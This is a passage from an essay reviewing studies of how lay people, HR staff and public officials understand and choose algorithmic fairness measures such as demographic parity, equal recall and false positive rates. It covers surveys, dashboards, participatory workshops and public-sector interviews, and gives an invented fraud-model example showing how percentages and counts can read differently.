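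The second survey randomly assigned each of 349 people one of four hiring rules. The average score was 53%, which is not far above guessing, since seven of the nine original questions offered only two answers. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. The hardest rule was equal false negative rates, under which a manager turns down the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. People who got this rule scored 11 points lower than those who got demographic parity.

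Requiring equal false negative rates is equivalent to requiring equal recall, the Los Angeles measure. Several participants wrote that they did not understand why anyone would turn down a qualified candidate. An agency could instead say that the same share of people who need help in each group should get it, but no participants saw this positive version on its own, so the study doesn't show whether it is easier to understand. The 11-point difference is also less reliable than it looks, because the two sets of participants were not scored on the same questions. The researchers dropped questions that did not fit with the rest, which left seven for demographic parity and four for false negatives.

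In both surveys, people who understood the rule less also objected to it less. The link was weak in the second survey but clear in the first, where people who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of 9 for comprehension and people who agreed with it averaged 5.5. An official's agreement in a meeting is therefore not proof that a data scientist's explanation worked. Many people also replace the rule with their own without saying so. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people admitted answering at least partly from their own ideas of fairness.

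### Percentages and counts

Data scientists usually show a model's errors in a confusion matrix, a table with predictions along one side and actual outcomes along the other. Readers must look across the table for some measures and down it for others, which *Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users (Poster)* (2014) calls tedious and error-prone.

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, tried to make confusion matrices easier for lay readers to understand. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) summarises their work. They interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out what lay readers struggled with, then designed four alternatives, using predictions of reoffending as the example. A flow chart and a bar chart worked best. According to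 *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020), the flow chart helps people see which way to read the data, the bar chart helps them judge quantities, and showing totals helps them compare two tables. The result concerns how well people understood a model's performance, which is only part of choosing between models.

Even without a chart, the choice of numbers makes a difference. Suppose an invented model selects people for fraud investigations. A data scientist might present it like this:

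| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 2% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |

The same results look different as counts of people:

| Out of 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly selected | 60 | 12 |
| Wrongly selected | 45 | 49 |
| Total selected | 105 | 61 |
| Committed fraud but missed | 40 | 8 |
| Rightly left alone | 855 | 931 |

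An official reading the percentages would probably conclude that the model treats the groups alike. The counts show that 49 of the 61 investigations in group B would be mistakes, compared with 45 of 105 in group A. People could work this out from the percentages, but few would do so in a meeting. An agency probably needs both tables, because the counts make it harder to see that recall is equal. The reader has to notice that 60 out of 100 is the same share as 12 out of 20.

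### Spotting a bias without understanding the measure

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard they had designed with human resources (HR) staff. They recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online and asked them to examine a system that suggests vacancies to candidates, using invented data. Participants spent about 17 minutes on the tasks in a session of just over an hour.

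Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a trait of their choice. Only four named the wrong group, while 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the trait ("gender") instead of the group ("female").

They understood the measures much less well. The median score on a test made up mostly of open questions was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. These scores did not predict who found the disadvantaged group, but time spent on the task did. The dashboard shows which groups have the worst results, so a user can find the disadvantaged group without knowing what the numbers mean. That may be enough to report a problem, but choosing between equal recall and equal false positive rates requires knowing whom each error harms. FairAware's four measures include neither of these, so the study did not test how well participants would understand them.

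People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. It correlated much more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). HR staff did no better than job seekers, and those with more years of experience were no better at identifying the disadvantaged group.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short checks into such tools, such as asking which way a score would move if one group's results got worse. They also suggest weighting people's opinions in group decisions by how well they understand the measures. A public agency would find that hard to defend, because Saha and colleagues' results suggest it would reduce the influence of people with the least education. The tools could instead give a better explanation to people who answer wrongly. Specialists can also make mistakes. The FairAware paper uses the belief that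 a high "impact ratio" means an algorithm is fair as an example of a misunderstanding, but that belief is correct under the paper's own definition, which divides a group's rate by that of the most privileged group.

### What people choose with a researcher beside them

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI training to make the decisions that specialists normally make. They recruited 30 people for individual sessions of nearly two hours about a credit-rating model. They analysed the 26 who judged fairness by the model's results. Each participant chose which traits to protect, picked a measure for each trait and set the largest gap they would accept.

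The 26 participants protected six traits on average, including some that the law does not cover, such as whether an applicant had a telephone number on file. Twenty of them used different measures for different traits. The most popular measure was counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same if only the protected trait changes. Nobody chose demographic parity, although the Dutch technical agreement makes it a minimum requirement. These choices conflict less than they seem to, because Dutch agencies use demographic parity to find gaps that need explaining, while the participants were deciding what fairness is.

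For the most common pairings of trait and measure, participants accepted gaps of about 3% to 6% on average, while specialists often allow 10% or 20%. But participants could be strict without giving anything up, because they ranked their priorities without having to say how many correct predictions they would sacrifice for a smaller gap. Such strict limits are also hard to test on small samples like the model's 200 test applicants, where chance alone can easily produce a gap of more than five points.

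All but one of the 30 people recruited had a university degree, but nine participants still said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand.

Much the same team ran a second study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026). They asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words before showing them any measures. A researcher then explained the standard measures with illustrated cards and helped them turn their ideas into formulas. The sessions took about 95 minutes, and participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz at the end.

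These scores are not comparable with the FairAware result, although they look far better. The quiz was multiple choice, so participants could recognise or guess an answer, and nobody took it beforehand. Still, these participants had someone to ask, as an official working with a data scientist would.

Three of the 18 arrived at the false negative rate without being shown it, because they wanted to protect people with good credit from being refused. Saha and colleagues' respondents, who were given a finished rule about false negatives, found it the hardest of the four. A measure may be easier to understand for people who already have the concern it addresses. Twelve of the 18 also wanted rules about how the model works, for example that it should not use gender at all, and comparisons of error rates cannot express such rules.

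### One answer with several meanings

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* asked about a model like Allegheny County's screening tool. The researchers interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, for about 90 minutes each. Participants looked at invented cases based on the county's data. For each of five traits, including the child's age and the family's race, they said whether a fair algorithm should follow three rules.

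Two thirds of the answers supported equal false positive and false negative rates, while 43% supported rating the same share of each group as high risk and 42% supported ignoring the trait. This ranking is weak evidence, partly because each person gave the same answer about equal error rates for all five traits, so the two thirds represents only eight of 12 people. The interviewers also described that rule as making predictions "equally accurate", an attractive description that may have increased support for it.

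The reasons were more informative than the totals because participants had understood the questions differently. Some thought they were being asked whether equal rates were enough to make an algorithm fair, others whether equal rates were necessary, and others whether anyone should force an algorithm to produce them. One parent would have liked to see equal high-risk ratings but answered "no" because they thought a fair algorithm need not have them. A student answered "no" because they worried that the algorithm "would be focused on meeting a number". A simple tally would group both with people who saw nothing wrong with unequal rates. An agency that consults the public should therefore ask what would follow from a "yes" and record the reasons for each answer.

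The same student explained, without using statistics, a problem that data scientists can miss when a label records only what somebody noticed. Children under five are not yet at school, so fewer adults see them. A higher referral rate among older children therefore does not mean that more of them suffer abuse.

Participants found it hard to agree on individual cases. The researchers showed them 14 pairs of cases and asked which child, if either, the algorithm should prioritise. All 12 participants agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. Twelve people are too few to show what parents or social workers in general think. The researchers found the parents through social media and parent groups, so these parents may never have dealt with a child-welfare agency.

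### Who explains the measures inside an agency

In a public agency, the person who has to explain fairness measures also has a model to deliver. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for the public sector in five OECD countries. They found that the problems fairness researchers were trying to solve did not match these people's working conditions. They suggested tools to detect when data from other sources change over time, and to help managers and frontline staff identify risks and contribute what they know.

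*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 people about Dutch public-sector projects, ten of them in social security. One developer said that the team defined possible measures with the municipality, but that two team members made the final choice. A manager relied on the technical team to judge error rates and bias, and called the question of when a model is good enough "a bit of a grey area". Another manager said that bias analysis took a long time to explain and that even experts sometimes failed to understand it.

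Officials and developers can also agree on a measure while meaning different things by it. An adviser said policymakers found it hard to see that a "true positive" has several interpretations. The person flagged might have committed fraud, or might have been unable to fill in the forms properly. Explaining the formula for precision would not reveal that disagreement.

Dankloff and colleagues conclude that developers dominate, that officials often lack the technical skills to judge a model's limits, and that citizens are largely absent. They base this partly on how often interviewees mentioned each role, with developers mentioned 189 times and the people affected 22 times. Those counts depend on who was interviewed, which was three developers, five managers and three advisers. The evidence about what policymakers and frontline staff fail to understand therefore comes from other people.

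The managers' remarks about citizens deserve some scepticism for the same reason. One described a citizens' council as hard to get out of "anger mode", and another complained that citizens had given a general "no to technology" instead of asking a targeted question. The manager of Amsterdam's welfare pilot also thought the Participation Council was too emotional. But people who say no to a project may have understood the proposal well. They are objecting to the agency building the model at all, although it has only asked them how to build it.

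Agencies need to discuss that earlier question before developers write any code. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues designed the Situate AI Guidebook (2024), a toolkit to help different stakeholders discuss proposals for public-sector AI at this stage (cited in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, 2026).

### A workshop at a non-profit lender

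Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, give a detailed account of how to run such a discussion. They worked with Kiva, a US non-profit through which individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Its recommendation system influences which borrowers each lender sees. Nine employees from five departments took part in three online workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. The workshops went roughly as follows:

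1. Participants described a time when they had worried about whether something at Kiva was fair, and the group drew up a list of factors that matter.
2. The facilitator set a concrete task. In the first session it was to design search results for a new lender, and in the second a personalised email to an existing one.
3. The group chose the three most important factors and discussed how prioritising each would affect lenders, borrowers and Kiva's local partners.
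4. They described what the search results or the email would then look like.
5. They discussed which measurements would show that Kiva had achieved fairness, got halfway or failed.

Kiva's employees, unlike users of the metric-choice tree, started with cases they knew and turned to measurements last, so they didn't have to learn a list of definitions first.

Each group agreed on three indicators. The most popular were how many lenders Kiva wins over and how often loans get fully funded when they are about to expire or nearly funded. But the groups could not combine their indicators into an overall judgement, because nobody knew how improving one would affect the others. One employee suggested choosing weights, watching the results and adjusting them. A data scientist could have helped by using past data to calculate the effects of several options, as the Los Angeles team did.

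No borrowers took part, and employees spoke from what they knew about borrowers. The study also ended before any decision was made. The researchers intend the results to inform a dashboard but do not report whether the workshops changed what Kiva recommends.

### From volunteers to officials

Officials have some advantages over the people in these studies. Most probably have more education than the average survey respondent, and they can return to a question over several months. They may not need to master every measure, since they can draw on their experience of the programme, as Philadelphia's managers did. However, the FairAware results suggest that professional experience may not make up for gaps in their understanding of the measures.

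The subject matter of these studies is less transferable. Being selected benefits people in hiring and lending but not in a fraud check, so a rule that confuses job applicants might be clear to a fraud investigator, or the other way round. Kiva's employees were deciding how to distribute attention among borrowers, and their decisions didn't lead to investigations or weekly visits to a probation officer.

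Unlike the volunteers, officials also have to defend their choice of fairness measure to a city council, a court or a newspaper. That pressure could make them more careful, but it could also lead them to favor whichever measure makes their agency look best, which they would find more easily if they understood the measures well.

None of these studies compares the decisions an agency made with and without this kind of help, or what happened to the people affected. Verheyden and colleagues tested understanding before and after people used a dashboard, and Shen and colleagues compared ways of presenting errors. Researchers could run a more useful experiment fairly cheaply. They could ask managers to write down what they want a programme to achieve, then offer them a set of options like those in Los Angeles, with percentages for half of the managers and counts of people for the rest. Within weeks,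 they could see which managers had picked the option that best served their stated aim.
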